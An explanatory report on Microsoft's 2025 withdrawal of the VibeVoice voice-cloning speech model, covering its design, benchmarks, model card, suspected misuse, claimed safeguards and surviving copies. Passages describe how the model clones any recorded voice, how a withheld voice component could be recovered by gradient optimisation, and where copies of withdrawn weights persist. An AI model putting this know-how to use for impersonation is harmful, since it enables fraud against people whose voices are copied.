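# Microsoft's disabling of the VibeVoice speech model repository, 2025

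## What was VibeVoice, and how did it imitate a voice?

VibeVoice was a Microsoft text-to-speech model, which turned written text into spoken audio. It could produce long conversations in voices that the user supplied. Microsoft gave the system away, then withdrew part of it, the code, less than two weeks later. It removed the code on 5 September 2025 after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub.

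Running a model like this requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and inference code, the program that loads the weights and produces output from them. Microsoft kept the two in separate repositories, which are online folders of code or model files. The code was on GitHub, and the weights were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Hugging Face repository for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, holds three large weight files that account for nearly all of its 5.41 gigabytes. It also has some small configuration files and a model card, the page where a developer states a model's intended uses, limits and safeguards, but no inference code.

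VibeVoice was an open-weight model, so anyone could download the weights and run them on their own computer. Weights are much harder to replace than code. A competent programmer can write new inference code from a good description of the model, but new weights require a new training run. *VibeVoice*, the conference paper on the model (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports that training the smaller model took about 170 hours on 64 data-centre processors and used a private collection of podcast audio.

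### The release of August 2025

A team of thirteen at Microsoft Research published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. According to *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), text-to-speech models could already speak a short passage convincingly in one voice. To make a podcast with them, however, a producer had to generate each line separately and join the clips, and the speakers did not sound as if they were responding to each other. The team designed VibeVoice to produce the whole conversation in one pass, up to 90 minutes long and with up to four speakers, in English or Chinese. The four-speaker limit matches the training data, from which the team removed every recording with more than four speakers.

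The model came in two sizes. VibeVoice-1.5B contains a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, and VibeVoice-Large, also called VibeVoice-7B, contains one with 7 billion. Ecosyste.ms' *VibeVoice*, an index entry that preserves Microsoft's README file from the day of release, lists a maximum of about 90 minutes of speech for the smaller model and about 45 for the larger. The team trained both on progressively longer sequences but skipped the last stage for the larger model for lack of computing resources.

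In the same README, Microsoft dated the larger model's weights to 26 August and linked to them on an individual's Hugging Face account. It noted that the team still had to merge the models into an official repository. Microsoft released the code under the permissive MIT licence, recommended the model only for research and development, and warned that people could use convincing synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud.

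### From a recording to a voice

VibeVoice uses audio with 24,000 numbers, called samples, for every second of sound. Language models work on sequences of tokens, normally words or pieces of words, and minutes of raw samples would make a sequence far too long for them. Two components called tokenizers therefore compress the audio first.

The acoustic tokenizer preserves how a recording sounds. Its encoder compresses the audio in six stages, by factors of 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 and 8, which multiply to 3,200. Each resulting frame is a list of 64 numbers covering about 0.13 seconds of sound, and a matching decoder turns frames back into audio. The team trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce speech, and added random noise to the frames in between, on a scale fixed in advance, so the decoder had to learn to cope with slightly inaccurate frames. This tolerance matters when a model predicts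 the frames, because its small errors accumulate. In their 2026 conference slides on *VibeVoice*, Peng, Yu and colleagues credit it for stable speech over 90 minutes.

The semantic tokenizer preserves the words. The team trained it on speech recognition, so its frames track the content of the speech.

Peng and colleagues also built versions without separate frames for sound and meaning. On podcasts of up to 12 minutes, a model with only acoustic frames got 6.22 percent of words wrong, compared with 1.84 percent for a model with both kinds. A third model, which combined sound and meaning in a single set of frames, got 3.55 percent of words wrong but imitated the voices less closely. Its score for speaker similarity, a measure explained below, was 0.45, compared with 0.64 for the model with separate tokenizers. To imitate a speaker, VibeVoice depends on acoustic frames that do not also have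 to carry the meaning.

To generate speech, a user supplies a script that marks who speaks each line and, for each speaker, a voice prompt: a recording that the output should sound like. The acoustic tokenizer turns every voice prompt into frames, and VibeVoice joins frames and script into one input sequence. Slightly simplified, it is

X = [z₁, z₂, …, z_N ; T₁, T₂, …, T_N]

where z₁ stands for the frames of speaker 1's voice prompt, T₁ for the text of speaker 1's lines, and a label with the speaker's number precedes each item. The sequence includes no transcript of the voice prompt. The sound alone is enough.

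This sequence goes into Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that the team trained further. At each step, Qwen2.5 produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what should come next. An ordinary language model would use the hidden state to pick a word from a fixed vocabulary. Sounds have no fixed vocabulary, so VibeVoice passes the hidden state to a diffusion head, a small four-layer network that starts from random noise and removes it in ten rounds until an acoustic frame remains.

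In every round the diffusion head estimates the noise twice: once using the full hidden state (ε₁) and once with almost no context (ε₀). VibeVoice then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

ε = ε₀ + 1.3 × (ε₁ − ε₀)

A factor of 1 would give the plain estimate, and the factor of 1.3 makes the result follow the script and voice prompts more closely.

The acoustic decoder turns the finished frame into 0.13 seconds of audio. The semantic tokenizer processes that audio, and VibeVoice adds the combined acoustic and semantic information to the sequence before starting the next step. On a single NVIDIA A6000 workstation graphics card, VibeVoice-1.5B took about 50 seconds to generate a minute of speech, and VibeVoice-Large took about 58.

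Voice cloning means generating new speech that imitates a particular person's voice. VibeVoice does this whenever it receives its ordinary input, so a user doesn't need to turn on a special feature or train the model further for a new voice. The frames z₁ define how speaker 1 sounds, and nothing in the sequence indicates whether they came from an actor who agreed to the recording or a politician who did not.

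VibeVoice also imitated the recording conditions of the voice prompt. Microsoft noted in the README that a prompt with background music tends to produce speech with background music. Peng and colleagues found that ten rounds of noise removal kept the background texture of the original recording, while fifty gave cleaner audio that matched the voice prompt less well. The model could also make a voice speak another language while keeping its accent, though Microsoft called this ability unstable.

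### Why 90 minutes fit

A language model has a context length, a maximum number of tokens that it can handle at once. The voice prompts, the script and the generated speech all count towards it. For VibeVoice-1.5B the maximum is 65,536 tokens, and the sum for a 90-minute conversation runs as follows:

- 24,000 samples a second ÷ 3,200 = 7.5 frames a second
- 90 minutes = 5,400 seconds, and 5,400 × 7.5 = 40,500 frames of speech
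- at about two speech frames per text token, the script adds some 20,250 tokens
- 40,500 + 20,250 = 60,750 tokens

That leaves a little under 4,800 tokens for everything else, which is plenty, since a 30-second voice prompt takes up only 225. VibeVoice-Large was trained on sequences of at most 32,768 tokens. Its 45-minute limit follows from the same arithmetic, since speech and script of that length take up about 30,375 tokens.

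Ninety minutes of speech would not fit in the same context with an older tokenizer. Encodec, which Peng and colleagues use as their main point of comparison, produces 600 tokens a second at its higher quality setting. Ninety minutes would need 3.24 million tokens, and a context of 65,536 would be full after 109 seconds, even without the script. Microsoft advertised an 80-fold gain in compression, which is the ratio of Encodec's 600 tokens a second to VibeVoice's 7.5 frames. This ratio compares sequence lengths, not amounts of data, because each VibeVoice frame contains 64 continuous numbers, whereas an Encodec token is a single entry from a fixed list. The shorter sequence did have a drawback. On clean test recordings, VibeVoice's acoustic tokenizer scored lower than Encodec on a measure of intelligibility, although it scored higher on two automatic measures of sound quality.

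### How good the speech and the imitation were

For the technical report, the team compared both sizes of VibeVoice with four other systems. Each system voiced eight two-speaker dialogues written by a language model, which ran 3 to 15 minutes each and about an hour in total. Twenty-four listeners rated every version from 1 to 5 for realism, richness of expression and overall preference, and each listened for about six hours. Software measured word errors and the likeness of the voices.

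| System | Average rating | Speaker similarity | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-Large | 3.76 | 0.692 | 1.29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (Google) | 3.66 | not measured | 1.73% |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | 3.54 | 0.548 | 1.11% |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | 3.40 | 0.623 | 2.39% |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 2.99 | 0.543 | 5.94% |
| Sesame CSM | 2.89 | 0.685 | 2.66% |

In August 2025 anyone could download a model that listeners rated at least as highly as the speech services of Google and ElevenLabs. Its lead of 0.10 over Google's Gemini could easily be chance, because individual ratings varied by about a point in either direction and 24 listeners with eight dialogues give at most 192 ratings per system on each scale. Its lead of 0.36 over ElevenLabs is much harder to explain by chance. The comparison with Gemini also does not measure imitation, because Gemini did not accept voice prompts and spoke in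 its own default voices.

The ratings also don't test the 90-minute claim, since no rated dialogue ran longer than 15 minutes. A separate automatic test went up to 30 minutes. Beyond that, the public evidence consisted of demonstrations. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* describes one of them, a 93-minute discussion of climate change between four speakers.

Speaker similarity is the measure most relevant to voice cloning. A separate network converts the voice prompt and the generated speech into two lists of numbers that represent the characteristics of each voice. *CuteTTS* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the cosine similarity of the two lists, which reaches 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. VibeVoice-Large had the highest score in the comparison, 0.692, while VibeVoice-1.5B scored 0.548, below ElevenLabs. The gap between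 the two sizes was about as wide in the longer automatic test, where VibeVoice-Large scored 0.75 on podcasts of 12 to 30 minutes and VibeVoice-1.5B scored 0.59. Both sizes got the words right about equally often in these podcasts. Microsoft's documentation page, *VibeVoice-TTS*, also recommends the larger model as "considerably more stable" for Chinese.

The score probably understates how well the smaller model imitates voices, though. In an earlier test, 20 listeners rated how closely VibeVoice-1.5B and a rival model, CosyVoice 2, matched their voice prompts. They rated VibeVoice-1.5B higher, by 3.66 to 3.15 out of 5, even though CosyVoice 2 had the higher similarity score, 0.68 to 0.55. Peng and colleagues suggest that the score mainly reflects timbre and neglects intonation and rhythm, which also influence listeners' ratings.

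All of these results are from 2025, and open models have since overtaken VibeVoice at imitation. *Emilia2* (2026), published in November, tested models on recordings of up to 30 minutes and four speakers. The open model MOSS-TTSD scored 0.81 for speaker similarity in English, and VibeVoice-1.5B scored 0.75. In *MOSS-TTSD*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had already compared their model with VibeVoice-Large on different dialogues. MOSS-TTSD was slightly ahead on English speaker similarity, 0.73 to 0.71, but VibeVoice-Large made slightly fewer word errors. Model size also matters less than it did. On short English clips, CuteTTS, with about 0.2 billion parameters, scored 0.765 to VibeVoice-1.5B's 0.689.

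## What did Microsoft remove, and how has it handled the model since?

### 4 and 5 September 2025

Microsoft's notice is dated 5 September 2025, but the code had most likely disappeared a day earlier. The best evidence is a note on the software site PyPI (2025) by someone outside Microsoft who had copied the code about two days before and put the copy online on 4 September. This person wrote that Microsoft had deleted the GitHub repository "earlier today", along with the "7B model", VibeVoice-Large, on Hugging Face. The next day, they added that the repository was public again, without its code, and quoted Microsoft's notice in full.

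The log of a community copy, which people outside Microsoft keep online, has the same sequence. It records a backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had removed the "original repo and models", and the return of the repository on 5 September. The log is probably not an independent source. It looks like a shortened version of the PyPI note, and its entry on unofficial training code has the same date and nearly the same wording. But it refers to "models" in the plural, while the PyPI note mentions only the larger one.

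AEmotion Studio, which keeps copies of the VibeVoice models for a program called MAESTRO, instead dates the removal of VibeVoice-Large to 5 September. Its collection includes a speech-recognition model from January 2026, so the current version of the page dates from at least four months after the removal. AEmotion Studio may have taken the date from Microsoft's notice. Time zones could also explain the one-day difference, because the evening of 4 September in the United States is already 5 September in China. The earlier date is better supported because it comes from a note written that day. By 4 September, the code had been public for ten days and VibeVoice-Large for nine.

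### Which parts went and which stayed

Microsoft treated the parts of the release differently, and accounts that speak of "the model" being deleted blur this.

| Part | September 2025 | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code for both models (GitHub) | Microsoft removed it, then reopened the repository without it | Still disabled in September 2026 |
| VibeVoice-Large weights (Hugging Face) | Microsoft withdrew them | Still disabled in September 2026 |
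| VibeVoice-1.5B weights (Hugging Face) | Microsoft left them up | Still on Microsoft's page in August 2026 |
| Weights on ModelScope | Unclear | Unclear |

The Hugging Face page for VibeVoice-1.5B probably never went down. Users opened discussions there titled "The GitHub repository link is broken" (number 28) and "The github repo is deleted" (number 30), and in number 29 a user asked where VibeVoice-Large was. These complaints fit the short period when the repository was missing altogether, so users could evidently still reach the page then. Discussions from the launch also survive, and they would have vanished if Microsoft had deleted the page and created a new one. Microsoft could still have hidden the page for a few hours and reopened it, since that would leave no trace in the list of discussions.

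The account that last edited the model card, in January 2026, belongs to Furu Wei, according to his Hugging Face profile, *Furu Wei*. Wei, the last-named author of the VibeVoice paper, changed the card but left the weights in place, so not everyone had forgotten them. Microsoft's file list still contained the original weight files on 23 August 2026.

The weights were awkward to use without the code. Hugging Face automatically displays instructions for loading the model with Transformers, its library for running models, but several users reported that Transformers did not recognise VibeVoice. They needed a program from someone other than Microsoft to run it.

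Microsoft doesn't explain in any of its notices why it withdrew the larger model and kept the smaller one. It may have wanted to first remove the model that was better at imitating voices, but this is a guess. The reason could be more mundane, since Microsoft had also released the larger model's weights separately.

It is harder to establish what happened to the weights on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. In mid-September 2025, a user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, complained that VibeVoice had been gone from GitHub for ten days, and another suggested, "Try Modelscope." Some version was probably still there, but the second user did not mention its size or whether it came from Microsoft's account.

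### Three wordings

In its original notice, Microsoft wrote that it had "disabled this repo" until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Out-of-scope use is any use that the model card excludes.

Microsoft could hardly meet the condition in its notice. It had no control over weights that people had already downloaded, and it still offered those of VibeVoice-1.5B. It could have added safeguards to a new version of the code, but people could have kept using the old one. Read literally, the notice meant that the code would never return. Microsoft may have meant a weaker condition than the one it wrote, such as making misuse difficult.

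Microsoft later rewrote the sentence and kept the date of 5 September. Its README still had the original wording in December 2025, but by 22 February 2026 the sentence ended with "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". Microsoft may have made the change when it released the speech-recognition model on 21 January, since it updated the page for VibeVoice-1.5B the next day, but the surviving copies of the README only show that it happened within those two and a half months.

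The new sentence was more accurate, because by then the repository held working code for another speech model and was no longer disabled. But the revision also dropped the condition for restoring the removed code, so someone who reads only the newer version cannot tell that Microsoft ever described the removal as temporary. Microsoft did not make the change everywhere. A copy of the VibeVoice project page, a separate website, still had the original wording in May 2026.

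The documentation page for the text-to-speech model, *VibeVoice-TTS*, gives a third version. Its installation and usage section contains a single line: "Disabled due to widespread misuse." The line appears in copies of the page from April 2026 and 6 September 2026. It is a much stronger statement about the cause than Microsoft's notice, which mentioned "instances" of inconsistent use and could mean a handful. "Widespread" implies many cases or many users, but Microsoft gave no figures for either.

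Microsoft's word "widespread" is weak evidence of how much misuse there was. Microsoft may have learned of more misuse after September, or someone may have summarised the notice loosely. The page does not seem carefully written, since it lists the VibeVoice-Large weights as disabled but further down still recommends that model to people who have trouble with Chinese.

### A speech model with preset voices

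Microsoft released its next text-to-speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, in the same repository on 3 December 2025. This smaller model for live use could begin speaking about 300 milliseconds after receiving text, accept more text while it spoke, and continue for about ten minutes.

The README that the PyPI author saved in early September already listed a "VibeVoice-0.5B-Streaming" as on its way, so Microsoft did not design this model as a replacement after the misuse. Microsoft did change how users chose a voice. It provided the voice prompts in an "embedded format", as ready-made numerical data, instead of letting users supply their own recordings. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team.

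Microsoft said it chose this format "to mitigate deepfake risks" and to reduce the delay before the first sound. The second reason is unrelated to the misuse of the earlier models, so the format is not purely a response to the events of September. On 16 December Microsoft added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 more English voices in different styles. AEmotion Studio's copy contains 25 preset voices.

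Preset voices make it hard for someone without programming skills to imitate a colleague from a recording, but they may not stop an expert. In the Hacker News discussion, months before this release, one user argued that a missing voice component is easy to recreate "by passing the gradients through the soft prompt". In this method, a program substitutes arbitrary numbers for the voice data, has the model produce speech, and compares the result with a recording of the target. Because the weights are available, the program can calculate how each number contributed to the error and adjust it, repeating this until the output resembles the target. The user was writing about such models in general and reported no experiment, but the argument applies to any open-weight model whose only protection is that the developer withholds the part that reads recordings.

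Microsoft had been more cautious with an earlier voice-cloning model, VALL-E 2. In June 2024, its researchers reported that the model's speech matched human recordings on two standard test sets. They also warned of impersonation and said they had no plans to put the model into a product or expand public access. In their view, a system that imitates real people's voices should include a way to confirm that the speaker has agreed to it.

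Furu Wei was also an author of that work, so at least one senior member of the VibeVoice team knew of the risk. Microsoft published a description and samples of VALL-E 2 but withheld the weights, whereas its VibeVoice release included everything a user needed to imitate a voice. VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B has public weights but a restricted choice of voices. Microsoft applied that restriction only to the new model, and continued to offer the weights of VibeVoice-1.5B, which accepts any recording.

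### From speech to transcription

Most of the project's later releases turn speech into text. VibeVoice-ASR, which Microsoft released on 21 January 2026, transcribes up to an hour of audio in one pass and marks who spoke and when. It does not generate speech, so it cannot be used directly to imitate someone's voice.

Microsoft was accordingly more open with VibeVoice-ASR. In *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the team committed to "comprehensive open-sourcing" of the weights, the inference code and the code for training the model further. Example training code for the text-to-speech model had also been on the to-do list when Microsoft closed the repository. In March, YanXia001's *Introducing VibeVoice ASR* (2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, announced that the model was available through Foundry, the company's catalogue of AI models. *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026), which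 Microsoft posted in August, describes a compressed version that runs on ordinary processors in small devices. Around the same time, the team added code for a version that transcribes speech as it arrives.

As of 28 July 2026, Microsoft's VibeVoice collection on Hugging Face showed about 701,000 downloads for VibeVoice-ASR and 649,000 for VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, both newer models, compared with 35,100 for the original VibeVoice-1.5B. VibeVoice-Large was not in the collection. These figures exclude copies obtained elsewhere, so they understate the use of the original models by an unknown amount.

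The withdrawal did little visible harm to the research team's standing. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, selected the text-to-speech paper for an oral presentation at its 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. Peng and colleagues presented results for both model sizes and did not mention in their slides that Microsoft had withdrawn the larger one. Under "Code & Checkpoints", they showed that the GitHub repository had risen to about 40,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. They also directed readers to that repository, which no longer contains the code for the model they described. The star count is a poor measure of interest in that model because the repository also hosts its successors.

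### Did Microsoft restore the code?

Some software companies give a different account on their blogs. According to Apidog, which makes tools for programmers, Microsoft disabled the repository temporarily and later "re-enabled the repo with added safeguards", including a spoken disclaimer that the audio was AI-generated.

The repository reopened on 5 September, within about a day, without the text-to-speech code. Speech-generation code returned in December, but it was new code for a different model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B. Microsoft's README of 30 May 2026 still linked to the weights of VibeVoice-1.5B but marked that model's online demonstration "Disabled", while the other two models each had a working link. More than three months later, the documentation still had no installation instructions for the original models.

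The spoken disclaimer also dates from the original release. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* mentioned it, along with a hidden watermark, when reporting that release. Both also appear in a copy of the model card for VibeVoice-Large, the model that Microsoft withdrew in September. Apidog seems to have presented these launch safeguards as the reason for a restoration that did not happen.

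Developments at Hugging Face make this mistake easier. In March 2026 Microsoft announced that Transformers supported VibeVoice, but this applied only to the speech-recognition model. Separately, developer Eric Bezzam contributed *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which lets people run the larger text-to-speech model with a development version of Transformers. It is hosted under the account "vibevoice", which looks official, but Microsoft's own models are under "microsoft". AEmotion Studio could not get the long-form speech code for its own collection from Microsoft's repository, so it took the code from a community copy.

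## What misuse could have prompted the removal?

In its notices about VibeVoice, Microsoft mentioned uses that did not fit the stated intent but did not specify any incident, victim, number or kind of misuse. Web and news searches found no fraud or impersonation case in which anyone named VibeVoice as the tool. Such cases may still have occurred, since a victim of voice cloning cannot easily learn which program was used.

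A social-media post on Lightnews (2025) attributed the removal to "reports of significant misuse" but linked only to Microsoft's repository, so its author had probably reworded the notice there. No title among the user discussions on Hugging Face mentions an incident. One of the earliest discussions is titled "Can I use this for voice cloning?", but most are about installation, hardware and other languages.

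### What Microsoft meant the model for

The best evidence of the "stated intent" is the model card. In the card for VibeVoice-1.5B, which survives in a copy, Peng and colleagues limit the model to research on "highly realistic audio dialogue generation". They then rule out several uses:

- imitating a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, for example for satire, advertising, ransom, social engineering (tricking someone into handing over money or access) or authentication bypass (fooling a system that identifies people by voice)
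- presenting generated audio as a genuine recording of real people or events
- converting voices live in telephone or video calls
- generating speech in languages other than English and Chinese
- generating music, background ambience or sound effects

The card also excludes anything illegal and, oddly for a model that produces audio, the generation of text transcripts.

The last two items on the list are there mainly because the model does these things badly. Someone who had VibeVoice read a French poem would be using it out of scope but harming nobody. Microsoft did not treat these limits as strict. Its README features an example of "spontaneous singing" and lists "English, Chinese and other languages" as supported. Microsoft is unlikely to have withdrawn its code over such uses, especially since it cited responsible use of AI as the reason.

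The first three items are more serious, but they still cover a wide range. A comedian's parody of a film star and a faked ransom call both count as impersonation without consent. The research-only limit is broader still. A company that used VibeVoice to make an advertisement, with a hired actor's recorded consent, would arguably have gone against the stated intent. Microsoft's notice could therefore refer to a few tasteless jokes or to organised crime.

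### How Microsoft could have learned of the misuse

Microsoft removed the code less than two weeks after making it public. The company could not see what people did with the model on their own computers, so it must have learned of the misuse in some other way. Someone could have written to the email address on the model card, where the team asked for reports of "unexpected/offensive behavior". Staff could have found clips posted online under the tool's name. Or people could have misused Microsoft's own online demonstration, where the company could see their requests.

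All of this makes public misuse more likely. Fake clips of politicians or celebrities fit well, because people who try a new voice model often post the results and name the model. This explanation is only an inference from the timing and the model card, and no specific clip supports it.

The idea that impersonation fraud prompted the removal is also an inference. The best clue is that Microsoft switched to preset voices in VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Microsoft was evidently worried about imitation of real people, but deepfakes include faked speeches by presidents as well as fraudulent calls from supposed relatives. It may also have been guarding against future misuse rather than responding to known cases. The timing counts somewhat against fraud, since fraudsters don't tell victims which software they used, so investigators would have had to identify it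 within days.

Live deepfakes are less likely to have prompted the removal. VibeVoice generates speech from text, so a caller would have to type each reply or add a program to transcribe his speech. Speed was a smaller obstacle. In their conference paper, Peng and colleagues describe the model as "well-suited for real-time applications" because it generates speech slightly faster than the speech plays, but The Decoder wrote at launch that VibeVoice was not built for real-time use.

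People could also have copied the voices of actors or narrators for commercial work. The model card mentions advertising, and this kind of misuse happens with other tools. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Voice Cloning Causes Widespread Rights Violations and Fraud in China* (2026), describes unauthorised copies of voice actors' voices and the difficulty victims have in tracing the source. The entry doesn't name any tool, so linking this misuse to VibeVoice is again an inference, and a weaker one.

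The idea that people used VibeVoice for sexual content is speculation from a September 2025 Hacker News thread, in which one user guessed at scams and another suggested "NSFW" (not safe for work). Neither offered evidence. The model card doesn't mention sexual content, although its language on impersonation without consent would cover a sexual recording in a real person's voice.

### Why impersonation was a reasonable worry

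Criminals were using synthetic voices before Microsoft released VibeVoice. Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, a glossary page from a security company, summarises an FBI warning of May 2025. Attackers posing as senior US officials had sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with their targets before trying to get into their personal accounts. An attacker could prepare such a voice message in advance from a script, which is how VibeVoice works. But the FBI issued this warning three months before the release, so it cannot be about VibeVoice.

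A more recent case suggests the possible scale of misuse. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance fraud in which callers used voice conversion, software that changes a live speaker's voice into another. DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, calculated that there were at least 351 victims for each person charged and at least 909 for each donated voice, which implies about 20,000 victims and 22 voices. These figures rest on charges that a court has not yet decided. Unlike in typical voice cloning fraud, the group apparently used voices that people had supplied and did not need to imitate anyone the victims knew. VibeVoice doesn't convert live speech, so the case is evidence that synthetic voices are useful to criminals, but it doesn't show how they used this model.

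Some of the figures are weaker evidence. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning and Scam Ads Lead to Financial Harm in China and Thailand* (2026) mentions a Chinese case in which scammers took 4.3 million yuan, roughly $600,000, in ten minutes. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't date the theft. The amount and duration match a case that police in Baotou publicised in 2023, before VibeVoice existed.

Software that detects synthetic speech would not have solved the problem. DuckDuckGoose cites VoxENES, a 2026 test of eight detectors on converted speech. The test used the equal error rate, the error rate of a detector set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best detector scored 28.98 percent, and five of the eight did no better than chance. Compressing the audio as a low-quality MP3 worsened one detector's rate to 48.4 percent. VibeVoice's output could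 be easier or harder to detect than converted speech.

The closest evidence on whether VibeVoice itself could fool a listener is its realism rating in Microsoft's own listening test. VibeVoice-Large averaged 3.71 out of 5 and VibeVoice-1.5B 3.59. A 3 meant acceptable speech with occasional unnatural moments, and a 4 meant speech close to a human's with minor shortcomings, so a typical listener noticed some flaws. But each dialogue lasted several minutes, which gave listeners much more time to notice flaws than a short voice message would. Peng and colleagues also did not include real recordings or ask listeners to tell real speech from generated speech, so these ratings can't show how often VibeVoice would fool someone.

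### The three safeguards

At launch, Microsoft described three safeguards in the model card. It had embedded a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", in every audio file and added an inaudible watermark that software can detect. It had also logged requests in hashed form to detect patterns of abuse. The Decoder and PYMNTS repeated Microsoft's claims about the disclaimer and watermark, but neither article describes any attempt to verify them.

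The disclaimer matters most for the question of misuse, because very few people will be fooled by a caller if they hear that the voice is AI-generated. If people did use VibeVoice for convincing impersonation, their audio either never contained the disclaimer or had it removed.

A safeguard's strength depends on where the developer puts it. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse a request, keep records or close an account. Microsoft sells voice cloning this way through its cloud service, Azure. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft's policy requires the consent of anyone whose voice a customer copies, although it was unclear how the company would enforce this. With an open-weight model, the user controls the computer and every program on it, so a safeguard in the inference code works only as long as the user runs that code unchanged. A safeguard in the weights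 is harder to bypass because it is part of every copy of the model.

AEmotion Studio makes the stronger claim that all three safeguards are "baked into the released weights". It also calls its list of out-of-scope uses "verbatim", but one item, circumventing the watermark or disclaimer, is on neither long-form model's card. The item may come from the card of another VibeVoice model. Either way, the page is not a careful record, and its claim about the weights needs checking for each safeguard.

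#### Logging

The claim is wrong in the case of logging, because weights cannot record a request or send it anywhere without a program, and Microsoft did not include one with the weights of VibeVoice-1.5B. The inference code could in principle have reported back to Microsoft, but the model card does not mention this. Microsoft most likely logged requests only on its own online demonstration.

Even there, the logs may have had limited value. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can practically recover the data from the code. If Microsoft hashed the scripts, it could see that someone had submitted the same script 500 times, but it could not read the script. The model card does not specify which parts of a request Microsoft hashed. Microsoft also promised in the card to publish overall statistics every quarter. These could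 have shown how common misuse was, but the news section of its README, which runs to March 2026 in one copy, does not mention any.

#### The spoken disclaimer

Microsoft's test results suggest that it did not train VibeVoice to add a disclaimer to everything it generates. In the technical report, Peng and colleagues tested VibeVoice-1.5B on about 1,000 short English clips and measured a word error rate of 3.04 percent. This measure counts extra words as errors. The six-word disclaimer "This segment was generated by AI" would add 60 percentage points to the error rate of a ten-word clip. Even if every clip were 100 words long, it would add 6 points, about twice the total measured.

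So the model almost certainly did not generate the disclaimer in this test. Peng and colleagues could have cut it from the audio before scoring, or trained the model further before the release, but they don't report doing either. It seems more likely that a program added the disclaimer to the finished audio, as a recording or a separately generated sentence, in which case it was never in the model's weights.

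#### The watermark

The watermark is harder to rule out. VibeVoice's acoustic decoder produces the final sound, and a developer can train a decoder so that all its output carries a hidden signal. But Peng and colleagues describe training the decoder to reproduce speech accurately and do not mention a watermark as a training goal. The technical report's section on risks warns about deepfakes but does not mention any of the three safeguards either. A watermark in the weights is therefore unlikely but still possible.

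The direct test would be to generate a clip with the weights alone and look for the signal, but detecting it requires Microsoft's detector or a description of the signal. Microsoft promised in the model card that third parties could verify whether audio came from VibeVoice, but gave the team's contact address instead of a link to a tool. A journalist with a suspicious recording therefore depended on Microsoft for an answer, which may be one reason nobody has publicly traced a case to the model.

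A working watermark might also not survive ordinary handling of the audio. Wen and Innuganti (2025) tested a range of audio watermarking methods and found that none withstood every distortion they tried. They did not report testing VibeVoice's watermark.

#### What the released code contained

If the disclaimer and watermark were not in the weights, they had to be in the code. The surviving copies are only partial evidence. One is part of Sarracino's *VibeVoice ComfyUI* (2025), an add-on for ComfyUI, a program in which users connect processing steps on screen. Sarracino included Microsoft's code after the repository disappeared and reported no functional changes to it. A published listing of his files includes components for text, diffusion and streaming, but none for watermarking or logging, and the add-on requires no dedicated watermarking package. In his single-speaker example, the audio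 goes straight from the model to playback.

This is inconclusive because the listing lacks the main inference file, where Microsoft could easily have put a disclaimer or watermark. The later version for Hugging Face's Transformers library, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, has a similar gap. Its model card lists all three of Microsoft's safeguards, but its sample code clones a voice and saves the result to a file without any visible step for a disclaimer. This is a new implementation, though, so Microsoft's original code may have worked differently.

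If the original code lacked the disclaimer and watermark, Microsoft had released a voice-cloning model without protections it had publicly described. It would then have had reason to withdraw the code quickly, even if the misuse it had found was minor. This is speculation, but anyone with a complete copy of the original code could check whether the protections were missing.

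## Why did copies survive, and what did the removal achieve?

By the time Microsoft explained the removal on 5 September 2025, other people had already put the code and the VibeVoice-Large weights back online. Copies of both were still available in 2026. The removal ended official support and probably made the model harder to use for people without programming skills, at least for a while. Its effect on misuse is unknown because no figures exist for misuse before or after.

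### Copies of the weights

A Hugging Face user called aoi-ot posted an early and popular copy of VibeVoice-Large. AEmotion Studio, which took its own copy from there, dates the upload to 4 September 2025. This roughly matches aoi-ot's Hugging Face profile, which on 11 September listed the files as last updated eight days earlier. Microsoft probably withdrew the weights on the day of the upload, so aoi-ot may have posted the copy only hours before or after.

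After about a week, the profile showed 18,200 downloads of this copy. A second upload of the larger model had another 1,410, while a copy of VibeVoice-1.5B, which Microsoft still offered, had only 278. One person or automated program can download the same files many times, so these figures don't count individual people. They still suggest that many users wanted the withdrawn model and found it easily.

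Other users then duplicated aoi-ot's copy. Vladiussion, who thanked aoi-ot for the "HF reupload", still had a duplicate online in August 2026, and AEmotion Studio's version was online in May. Both would have stayed online even if aoi-ot had deleted the files.

In May 2026 a Hugging Face user called LeeAeron was offering another copy of the larger model, with weights taken from Microsoft's own ModelScope account. LeeAeron doesn't say when the model was on ModelScope.

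LeeAeron's copy had 64 downloads in the previous month and Vladiussion's had 3. Most users may have gone to a better-known copy, so these low counts don't mean that interest in the model had collapsed.

### Copies of the code

The main community copy of the code is a GitHub repository called vibevoice-community. At first it only partly replaced Microsoft's repository. An early version survives in brenth82's copy, with a log that ends on 6 September 2025. Its sample commands still tried to fetch VibeVoice-Large from Microsoft's Hugging Face address, which no longer hosted the weights. By May 2026, the commands in the community copy's README fetched both long-form models from a community account.

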